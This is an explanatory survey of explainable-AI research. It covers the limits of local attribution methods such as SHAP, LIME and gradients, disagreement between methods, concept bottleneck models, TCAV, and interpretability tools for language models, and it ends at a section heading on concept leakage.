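Günther and colleagues prove more generally that gradients are uninformative over the set of all differentiable functions, but informative over functions with limits on both the slope and its rate of change. A limit on the slope alone is not enough. Knowing that the model is almost a straight line doesn't help either if the line may have tiny, steep ripples, because the slope at one point is then the slope of a ripple. In a decision tree, the score is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives almost no information about where the jumps are.

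### SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations

SHAP uses the model's behaviour across much of the input space, but it also fails, for a different reason than a slope does. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate any other file in a tiny region and give it any score without changing those SHAP values. The other methods fail in a similar way.

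| Explanation | Uninformative over | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Limits on the slope and on its rate of change |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | A limit on tree depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | A limit on tree depth |
| Counterfactual explanation | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | A limit on tree depth, or a limit on how steeply the score can change (a Lipschitz condition) together with the altered case's score |

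Two kinds of explanation remain informative even over trees of any depth. An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% is informative because it fixes the output throughout a region. A counterfactual explanation is informative if no closer case is guaranteed to have a different output, since every closer case must then receive the same recommendation as the applicant. Practical programs stop when they find a nearby altered case, so they cannot guarantee that it is the closest.

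A developer can also accompany a gradient with a promise that it varies by no more than a stated amount within a stated radius. Günther and colleagues show that this makes gradients informative even when the user otherwise knows only a limit on the slope, though the user still has to trust the promise. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study a related check, in which an outside auditor or a group of users pools many outputs and explanations and looks for inconsistencies. They derive bounds on the number of queries this takes.

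### Does the result apply to a trained model?

Although a bank has only one model, trained to fit past loans, the theorems concern a set of functions, F, which represents what the user knows about that model. A developer who limited the trees to three levels can learn something from a SHAP chart that an officer cannot, if the officer knows only that the model "uses trees". The results therefore limit what a particular person can infer, and knowing more about the model relaxes that limit. How much it does so is unclear, because the definition allows only a yes or no answer. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a measure of how much an explanation reveals, and that even image classifiers with low curvature form a very complex set.

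The complexity measure is also strict, because it lets the best-fitting function be chosen after the test cases are known. If an anchor has 95% precision, then by definition 95% of the cases that satisfy its rule get the same output from the bank's actual model. This is useful to an officer, but the theorem classes the anchor as uninformative because some function in the set could place its 5% of exceptions on exactly the cases under test. The theorem rules out certainty about any specified file, but a statistical statement about files in general can still hold.

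Another objection is that a local explanation should account for one decision and doesn't have to reveal anything about the rest of the model. In one example from the paper, a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, and SHAP correctly recovers how far each feature's term is from its average. Yet SHAP is still uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily jagged. Günther and colleagues reply that all the practical methods compute their explanations by probing the model at other points, so an explanation necessarily restricts what the model can do there. They also argue that nobody can judge an explanation method from isolated explanations.

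Which side is right depends on what the officer does with the explanation. The SHAP chart correctly records how this score differs from the average. But an officer who has just learned that the debt is gone wants the score of a different file, and the theorems restrict that kind of inference. Günther and colleagues go further and find it hard to see current methods as appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including those under the European Union's AI Act, unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. Their conclusion does not assume dishonesty or errors in computing the explanations.

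### Attributions that add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. It considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if the attributions and the baseline add up to the score. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that accumulates slopes along a path from the baseline to the case.

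The difficulty arises even when debt is the only feature. Suppose the baseline applicant owes 10,000 and scores 0.24, and our applicant owes 30,000 and scores 0.64. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, 0.40, to debt. In one possible model, the score rises steadily between the two debts. In another, it rises to 0.70 at 28,000 and then falls to 0.64 at 30,000. If our applicant pays off 2,000, the score falls in the first model and rises in the second, although the original attribution is 0.40 in both.

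Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for moderately rich sets of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, complete and linear attributions may be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. The theorem does not show that they fail on every model. It also does not cover LIME, because LIME's weights need not sum to any particular value.

Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. An officer who wants to know whether correcting a debt figure would change the recommendation can enter the new figure and read the new score, which takes one run and requires no theory of attribution. An attribution may still help the officer choose which of forty entries to check, which is an easier task than predicting the result.

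Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. They instead divide the input space into regions where the same features matter to a similar degree, and compute attributions for each region. They report that this avoids the instability of single-point explanations while keeping detail about the individual case.

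### When two features carry the same information

Correlated features make local explanations even harder to trust. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have both late payments and high debt, and the rest have neither. Model A uses only debt, scoring 0.80 if it is high and 0.10 otherwise. Model B does the same with late payments. The two models give every real applicant the same score. But for an applicant with both features, the marginal Shapley values under model A are 0.35 for debt and 0 for late payments, and under model B they are reversed. The explanations differ only because the models give different scores to combinations that no applicant has, such as high debt without late payments.

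Günther and colleagues use the same mechanism to show that SHAP can be uninformative even for a fairly simple set of functions when the data occupy only part of the input space. A supplier can exploit this to make a model's explanations look harmless. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on such explanations when the two sides' interests conflict.

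Even an honest developer may get model A from one training run and model B from the next. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They argue that the order within a collinear pair is effectively a coin toss. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who checked their proofs with the theorem-proving software Lean. That check covers the deductions, but not whether the definitions suit practical use. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over many models. In the example, an equal mix of A and B would give each feature 0.175. The average is more stable, but it doesn't describe the particular model that scored the applicant.

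### The same case, explained twice

LIME can also give different explanations for the same model and file, because it draws its altered copies at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this with a model of 200 decision trees that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. It repeatedly explained the predictions for 120 people, using 5,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation and 1,500 feature combinations for each KernelSHAP explanation. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. The two methods had different computing budgets, so the comparison holds only for these settings.

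The main experiment kept the model fixed and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands. With three bands of equal width, for instance, the model received 29 as the age of everyone below about 41. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its random variation in all six versions of the banding, while LIME's did so in only two. Running LIME just once per version could have made noise look like an effect. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the version, had a large change in the SHAP attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same.

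The order of the features was far more stable, and the three most important stayed the same in the typical case. A chart that shows the order of the main features is therefore more reliable here than one that shows values to two decimal places, though this evidence comes from one model and one altered feature. Patel also found that the fit of LIME's line to the altered copies hardly changed while its weights did, so displaying the fit, as LIME's inventors suggested, would not have warned the user.

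*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants of LIME designed to be more repeatable, including DLIME, which gives the same explanation every time. A repeatable explanation can still misrepresent the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. These are often the cases where a doctor would most like a second source of information.

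### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. They did not mind differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

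The paper turns these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method lists debt, late payments and income, and another lists late payments, debt and years in the job, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero. In tests with six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, disagreement was common across types of model and data. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

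How much methods disagree depends partly on k, the number of top-ranked features compared. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that SHAP and LIME agreed more than other pairs, particularly on the first few features, and that agreement between the less similar methods rose with k. Some of that rise is automatic, since two lists that include every feature must agree completely.

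Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) describes a shipment that six models all predicted would go by air. For most of them, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive contribution and LIME gave it a negative one. SHAP compares the actual quantity with those of other shipments, while LIME estimates the effect of a small increase. If the chance of air transport rises with quantity up to a point and then declines, a shipment just past the peak can have an above-average chance of going by air, even though a larger quantity would lower that chance. Such conflicts are to be expected under the framework in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, which covers eight popular methods that approximate the model over different neighbourhoods. When methods disagree in this way, an officer has to decide which comparison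 is relevant to the decision.

### Testing faithfulness by removing features

Researchers usually can't settle these disagreements by checking which explanation matches the model because, as Krishna and colleagues point out, the true importance of each feature is rarely known outside artificial examples. The usual substitute is a deletion test, which removes features in the order that the explanation ranks them and records the score after each removal. The faster the score falls, the better the ranking is supposed to be. An insertion test starts from an empty file and adds the top features first, so that a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. The freight study ran a deletion test, replacing the top features with their training averages and comparing SHAP and LIME with a random order.

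A model needs a value in every field, so these tests also have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. In the earlier two-feature loan model, with the population in which 90% have late payments and 10% have high debt, SHAP ranked late payments first when the baseline was a clean record and high debt first when it was the average applicant. The table shows the score after the first step of each test.

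| Test and replacement value | Late payments ranked first | High debt ranked first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, clean record | 0.20 | 0.30 | Late payments first |
| Deletion, values from other applicants | 0.74 | 0.35 | High debt first |
| Insertion, clean record | 0.30 | 0.20 | Late payments first |
| Insertion, values from other applicants | 0.35 | 0.74 | High debt first |

Each test favours explanations that define absence the same way the test does. A good result shows that the ranking suits that test, but it does not show that the test addresses the officer's question, let alone that the explanation would help anyone decide.

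Removal can also produce files unlike any in the training data, for which the model's output may mean little. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner show that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for inputs altered in the ways that explanation methods alter them. A drop in the score may then reflect how unusual the file is more than how important the missing feature was. A method called Remove and Retrain addresses this by retraining the model without the top features, so that it isn't tested on inputs it never learned to handle. But this requires access to the training process, and it tests a new model, which may have learned to use a correlated feature in place of the missing one.

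### Interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. She also found that for tables of meaningful features, such as loan files, a careful developer can often build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as a black box, and she disputed the belief that interpretability reduces accuracy.

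Defenders of post-hoc methods also argue from accuracy. Krishna and colleagues, despite their criticism, note that complex models such as deep neural networks often outperform simpler ones. They add that explanation tools are needed because predictive models are proprietary and increasingly complex, which makes them hard to understand. Padmanabhan and colleagues value methods that work with any model. As an example of the danger that makes such tools necessary, they cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on X-rays instead of signs of disease. They recommend the tools with stated limits, including that SHAP values describe associations and should not be used to compare patients across subgroups. Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree also weakens Rudin's first argument, since an explanation that is wrong somewhere may still be good enough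 for the case at hand.

The informativeness results partly support Rudin, because if an explanation is informative only when the model is simple, one might as well read the model. But a model can be "simple" in the sense these theorems use and still be unreadable. A neural network whose slopes change slowly satisfies the condition for gradients, although no officer could follow its computation. A tree twelve levels deep has limited depth but may have 4,096 endpoints. A local explanation of such a model can give a person information that they could not get by reading the model.

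Neither a readable scorecard nor a black-box model with an explanation reveals why borrowers default. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that a model can predict outcomes well, and an explanation can match the model, without the model working the way the world does. The same applies to a scorecard, since its points for debt may stand in for an illness or a lost job that the bank never recorded. An officer can recalculate a scorecard's result by hand after a file is corrected, and the bank can offer much the same with a black-box model by letting the officer rerun it.

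## How is a model's output put into human concepts?

A loan officer can follow a scorecard because its entries, such as debt and late payments, are concepts the officer already uses. An X-ray enters a model as a grid of brightness values, but radiologists don't grade arthritis by the brightness of single pixels. A list of pixel weights could be completely faithful to the model and still leave a radiologist unsure whether the model detected a bone spur. A concept-based explanation would use the radiologist's own terms, such as "bone spur."

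Developers usually display pixel weights as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most effect on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested what people learn from such maps. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs, some with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was right. They then ran each network on photographs without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers studied saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important one correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

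Tables of raw variables cause a milder form of the same problem. *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) uses hospital records with 43 attributes for each patient. Doctors think in terms of conditions such as hypertension, which may appear in seven of those columns as a diagnosis and various drugs. A chart with a separate bar for each drug leaves the doctor to combine the bars that relate to one condition.

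To explain a model's output in human concepts, someone has to supply the concepts and connect each one to the model. Methods differ mainly in who does this and how much work it takes.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works on a neural network that has already been trained. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a user and a program take five steps.

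1. The user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny step in that direction.
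5. It reports the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise, which is the TCAV score.

The calculation in the fourth step is

S(x) = ∇s(a) · v

where a stands for the activations for photograph x, s(a) is the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.8, 0.6). If the slopes of the zebra score for one photograph are 2 and −1, then S = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so a step towards "striped" raises the score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.90.

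Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras in one layer.

In two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But the workers did not see those scores, so the experiment does not show that people would interpret them better than saliency maps.

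Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, aneurysms typical of a higher grade had a relatively high score, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV only measures the model and offers no way to change it.

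With TCAV, the user chooses the concepts and can add one at any time without retraining the model. It can also work with few examples, since 30 photographs per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered for recognising dumbbells. But TCAV needs access to the network's activations, which a company that buys a model may not have. Mollapour and colleagues warn that the results can depend on the choice of examples and layer. Elshawi and Al-Mallah object that users must already know which concepts to ask about, so they can miss one that matters. The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the model's zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets 1.0, the highest possible value. And because the TCAV score summarises a whole class, it gives a doctor little information about an individual scan.

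### Concept bottleneck models

If developers know in advance which concepts practitioners use, they can build them into the model. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder g turns the input x into a value for each concept, and the predictor f computes the answer from those values alone:

answer = f(g(x))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A developer can take an existing network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. The researchers tried this on knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

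For an invented example, suppose a model has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0). The predictor computes

score = −1 + 3 × striped chest − 1 × warm eyebrow

and converts the score into the probability of a Savannah sparrow with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The table lists everything this predictor can do.

| Striped chest | Warm eyebrow | Score | Probability of Savannah sparrow |
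|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

For one photograph, the encoder detects a warm eyebrow but no stripes, so the probability of "Savannah" is 0.12 and the model predicts "Le Conte's". A birdwatcher who can see stripes on the chest changes that value from 0 to 1, which is called a concept intervention. The predictor then recomputes the score as 1 and the probability as 0.73, and the prediction becomes "Savannah". Changing the eyebrow value instead would raise the probability only to 0.27 and leave the prediction as "Le Conte's", so the birdwatcher can also use interventions to find out which concept the prediction depends on.

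The birdwatcher can read this predictor like a scorecard. But the encoder is still a neural network, and nothing in the model explains why it failed to detect the stripes. The birdwatcher can correct the value only because stripes are easy to see.

An intervention changes a value in the model, not the property itself. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can make the grade more accurate even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

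Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a bird model of this kind in an experiment with real users. The model had only six concepts, including a striped chest and a warm-coloured eyebrow, because earlier research suggested that people find long lists impractical.

### Training the encoder and the predictor

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

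- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images, and separately teaches f to predict the answer from the annotators' concept labels. In use, however, f receives g's predictions, which contain mistakes that f never learned to handle.
- Sequential training starts with g and then trains f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to them.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

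The table compares these models with an ordinary network. The first column of results gives the typical error (root mean square error) in the arthritis grade, which ranges from 0 to 3.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network after training on about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate, although joint training closed much of the gap. The ordinary network lost this advantage when the researchers pasted each species onto one type of background for training and a different one for testing. It then misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many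 species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and the encoder was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

Koh and colleagues then simulated interventions by replacing the detected concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but it was the most accurate with all ten concepts corrected, because its predictor had learned from true values.

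Joint training made corrections less reliable. On the birds, the jointly trained model was the most accurate of the three before corrections, but corrections did not improve it. An X-ray model trained with a very low λ became slightly less accurate when the program replaced its concept values with the true ones. Its units no longer matched their named concepts well, so a correct value could make the prediction worse. A developer who picks the model with the best unaided accuracy may therefore pick one that users cannot correct.

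*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) adopts sequential training as a compromise. The predictor learns from the kind of values it will receive in use, and the encoder is trained without regard to the answer, so it is not rewarded for encoding extra information in the concept values. Joint training does reward this, which can lead to concept leakage, where a concept's value carries information that its name does not describe. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a sign of leakage in jointly trained models with a single concept, which predicted the target far better than a predictor given that concept's true value.

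Before training a concept bottleneck model, the developer chooses a fixed set of concepts, usually by following experts, and annotators then have to label the examples with them. Bogani and colleagues trained the encoder of their bird model on 28,470 concept labels, while its predictor needed species labels for only 51 birds. Koh and colleagues point out that the extra work can be modest in medicine, where a doctor who must read a scan anyway can also record what it contains.

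An incomplete vocabulary is harder to fix. A developer can add a second path from the image straight to the answer, which recovers information the concepts miss. But that path may also carry information about the stripes, so setting "striped chest" to 0 would no longer remove all of their influence on the answer.

### Concepts from language and vision models

Developers can avoid most of the labelling by having other models propose the concepts and detect them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts and CLIP to match them to images. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase describes the image. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure to chest X-rays that had no concept labels.

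1. The language model GPT-4o proposes candidate phrases.
2. A program removes phrases longer than 50 characters and those too close to another phrase or to the name of a diagnosis. "Too close" means a cosine similarity above 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Without this filter, a "concept" could simply restate the answer.
3. The program also removes phrases that match none of the training images with a similarity of at least 0.2.
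4. For each remaining phrase, a version of CLIP trained on medical images measures its similarity to every X-ray. The program sorts these similarities into a high group and a low group, and labels the concept present in the first and absent in the second.

The method does not require anyone to confirm that an X-ray in the high group shows the property. Its last step always divides the images into two groups, even if they all show the property equally.

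The language model supplies the concepts here, which saves the developer labelling time but makes the method less reliable. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that GPT-3 can miss important concepts and that the method works best on the kinds of images CLIP handles well. It recommends working with a human expert on the list of concepts. For medical datasets that have human labels, it still recommends methods that use them.

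The dependence on CLIP may be avoidable. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert an existing image classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP or concept labels. They tested the method on more than 40 classifiers and report higher accuracy than bottleneck models that rely on CLIP.

The best source of concepts may also depend on the concept. Mollapour and colleagues compared two sources for retinal images, a program that outlines structures and a vision-language model. The outlining program located concepts in the image better, but for blood vessels the vision-language model's concept responded more faithfully when the researchers altered the image.

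### Clinicians' concepts around one patient

A hospital that wants to keep its existing model can fit a local surrogate to concepts instead of raw variables. Elshawi and Al-Mallah's CLEF, a variant of LIME, does this. It uses 1,000 records from the training data instead of altered copies of the patient's file. It translates each record into concepts, then fits a small decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the original model's outputs from those concepts.

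A concept in CLEF is a list of conditions on the raw variables, and it is present if the patient meets at least one of them. "Hypertension", for example, includes the diagnosis and six drug entries. A clinician starts each list with one condition, because doctors can easily think of a few but struggle to list them all. The program then proposes others, favouring those that would make the surrogate more faithful and that resemble conditions the clinician has already accepted. The clinician might accept insulin as part of "diabetes" but would reject it as part of "hypertension", even if adding it made the surrogate more accurate.

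Elshawi and Al-Mallah tested the method on a model that predicted the risk of death for 34,212 people who had taken a treadmill test. With five concepts, the surrogate reproduced the model's output in 87% to 88% of cases, compared with 67% for a logistic regression on the raw variables. The comparison somewhat favours the concepts because the "at least one of these" rule and the decision tree can capture patterns that the regression cannot.

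In the experiment, the program's questions were answered by a simulated user instead of a clinician. One of the paper's two authors compiled the correct lists in advance, and the simulated user accepted any proposal on them. A real clinician would face 35 questions, seven for each of five concepts. Because the published procedure runs on the sample around a single patient, a hospital would presumably have to reuse the answers for other patients.

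The explanations also depend on how the lists overlap. In one example, the surrogate attributes a patient's high risk to hypertension, obesity and dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats), and the counterfactual explanation is that the risk would be low without dyslipidemia. But a body mass index above 30 is on the lists for both obesity and dyslipidemia. A patient with such an index will be classed as having dyslipidemia for as long as the index stays above 30, so the counterfactual is impossible for that patient.

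### Why a different plan would fail

Some systems recommend a sequence of actions instead of a single answer, and the user may want to know why a different sequence would be worse. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) answers such questions in the user's own vocabulary. In its main example, from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system's plan has the character jump over a skull on the way to a key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why the character doesn't walk left or attack the skull instead.

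The system can run both alternatives in its internal model of the game and find that the first fails and the second costs more. To explain why, it needs the user's concepts, such as "skull on the left" or "on a ladder". For each concept, a program trains a classifier on game states with and without it. The program then builds a small symbolic model of the relevant part of the game, made up of statements about what an action requires and what it costs.

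When an action fails, the program lists the concepts that were missing at the time as candidates for what the action requires. For "move left", these might be "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The program then tries the action in nearby states. Whenever the action succeeds, the program rules out every candidate that is missing in that state too, since the action evidently doesn't require it.

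| State in which moving left succeeds | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|
| No skull on the left, holding the key | No skull on the left; holding the key |
| No skull on the left, on a ladder | No skull on the left |

The explanation is that moving left failed because a skull was on the left. If no candidate remains, the program reports that the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

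If an alternative works but has a higher cost, the program looks for the lowest cost of each action when certain concepts are present. In the skull example, attacking the skull when it is on the left is given a cost of at least 500. This is the lowest cost found in the program's sample, so a lower one could still exist.

Because the classifiers make mistakes, the program gives each candidate a probability and drops it only when the probability falls below 0.01. The program identified the correct concept in every test, but in one case the final probability was only 0.51. That concept was present in most states, so its presence when the action succeeded was weak evidence.

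In this method, users name the concepts and developers build classifiers for them. For one version of the box-pushing game *Sokoban*, six graduate students tried the game and then named 25 concepts. The researchers kept 18 and wrote scripts to generate examples of each. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, which would be hard to match outside a game whose states a script can generate.

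Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on other students, who played a version of *Sokoban* in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. After an invalid move, one group received the missing condition in words, while the other received a saliency map that included the switch. The group given words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 for the group given the map. The researchers left out 12 of the 60 participants because they had not reported looking at the explanation. The result suggests that naming a condition teaches a rule faster than highlighting an area. The experiment didn't measure whether people became better at judging a recommended plan.

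### Concepts inside language models

The possible subjects of a language model's output are too varied for anyone to list the relevant concepts in advance. Researchers therefore also look for concepts inside the model first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activations h of a language model from a large collection of directions d, using only a few at a time:

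h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the values a equal to zero

A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a direction and names it, for example "Golden Gate Bridge". The vocabulary can cover concepts that nobody thought to ask about, but building it requires training the autoencoder and naming many thousands of directions. Each name is a guess about what the direction represents.

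In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a model's activations using tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's own vocabulary. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the tokens the model produces now or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate what the activations generally lead the model to produce from how it uses them in one text. For a new prompt, the lens ranks every token, and the researchers read the top few.

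In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The sentence contained no arithmetic, but "nine" appeared in the lens at some layers and "seven" at later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the replacement word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

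To check whether these directions are special, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's internal representation into the part the lens covers and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The vocabulary takes no work to build, and the averaging is done only once for each model, but the lens requires access to the model's internal computation. It gives unclear results in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it misses concepts that take more than one token to express. Gurnee and colleagues propose it for safety audits, which are more a task for developers than for the people who act on a model's output.

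A concept can also influence the output without appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage written in the past tense, it chose a suitable next word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. So an auditor can't conclude that the model didn't use a concept just because the concept is missing from the lens.

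## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

The encoder produces a high value for certain photographs, and a developer has named that value "striped chest". A birdwatcher who reads "striped chest: present" may conclude that the model has found stripes on the bird's chest. Concept alignment is the agreement between what the value responds to and what a person means by the name.

The simplest test of alignment compares the model's concept values with labels from people. A model can pass this test without detecting the named concept. If most striped birds in the training photographs sit among reeds, a model that detects reeds could produce values for "striped" that match the labels well. Researchers therefore also check whether a concept's value contains information that its name doesn't cover, and whether the value changes when an unrelated part of the image does. *If Concept Bottlenecks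 are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) combines several such measures. One detects entanglement, where the value for one concept encodes another, as when a value named "bangs" also depends on hair colour.

### Information hidden in a concept's value

Concept leakage can occur even when every concept is detected correctly. Suppose species A and species B both have striped chests, and a model has to tell them apart using that concept alone. The encoder gives photographs of A a value of 0.62 and photographs of B a value of 0.58. The screen shows any value above 0.50 as "present". The predictor computes

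score = 100 × (value − 0.60)

and converts the score into the probability of species A with the formula from the earlier sparrow example.

| Species | Value of "striped chest" | On the screen | Score | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | Present | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.58 | Present | −2 | 0.12 |

The model identifies both species correctly, but it cannot be using "striped chest" to tell them apart, because both have one. The encoder has used the second decimal place of that value to convey something else, perhaps the shape of the beak. If a birdwatcher looks at a photograph of B and sets the value to 1 to confirm the stripes, the score rises to 40 and the probability of A to almost 1. The model now gives the wrong species, even though it had already detected the stripes and the birdwatcher was right to confirm them.

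Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the model's decimal values. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. If A and B are equally common, knowing that the chest is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty, and the decimal value removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

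### Why leakage is hard to prevent

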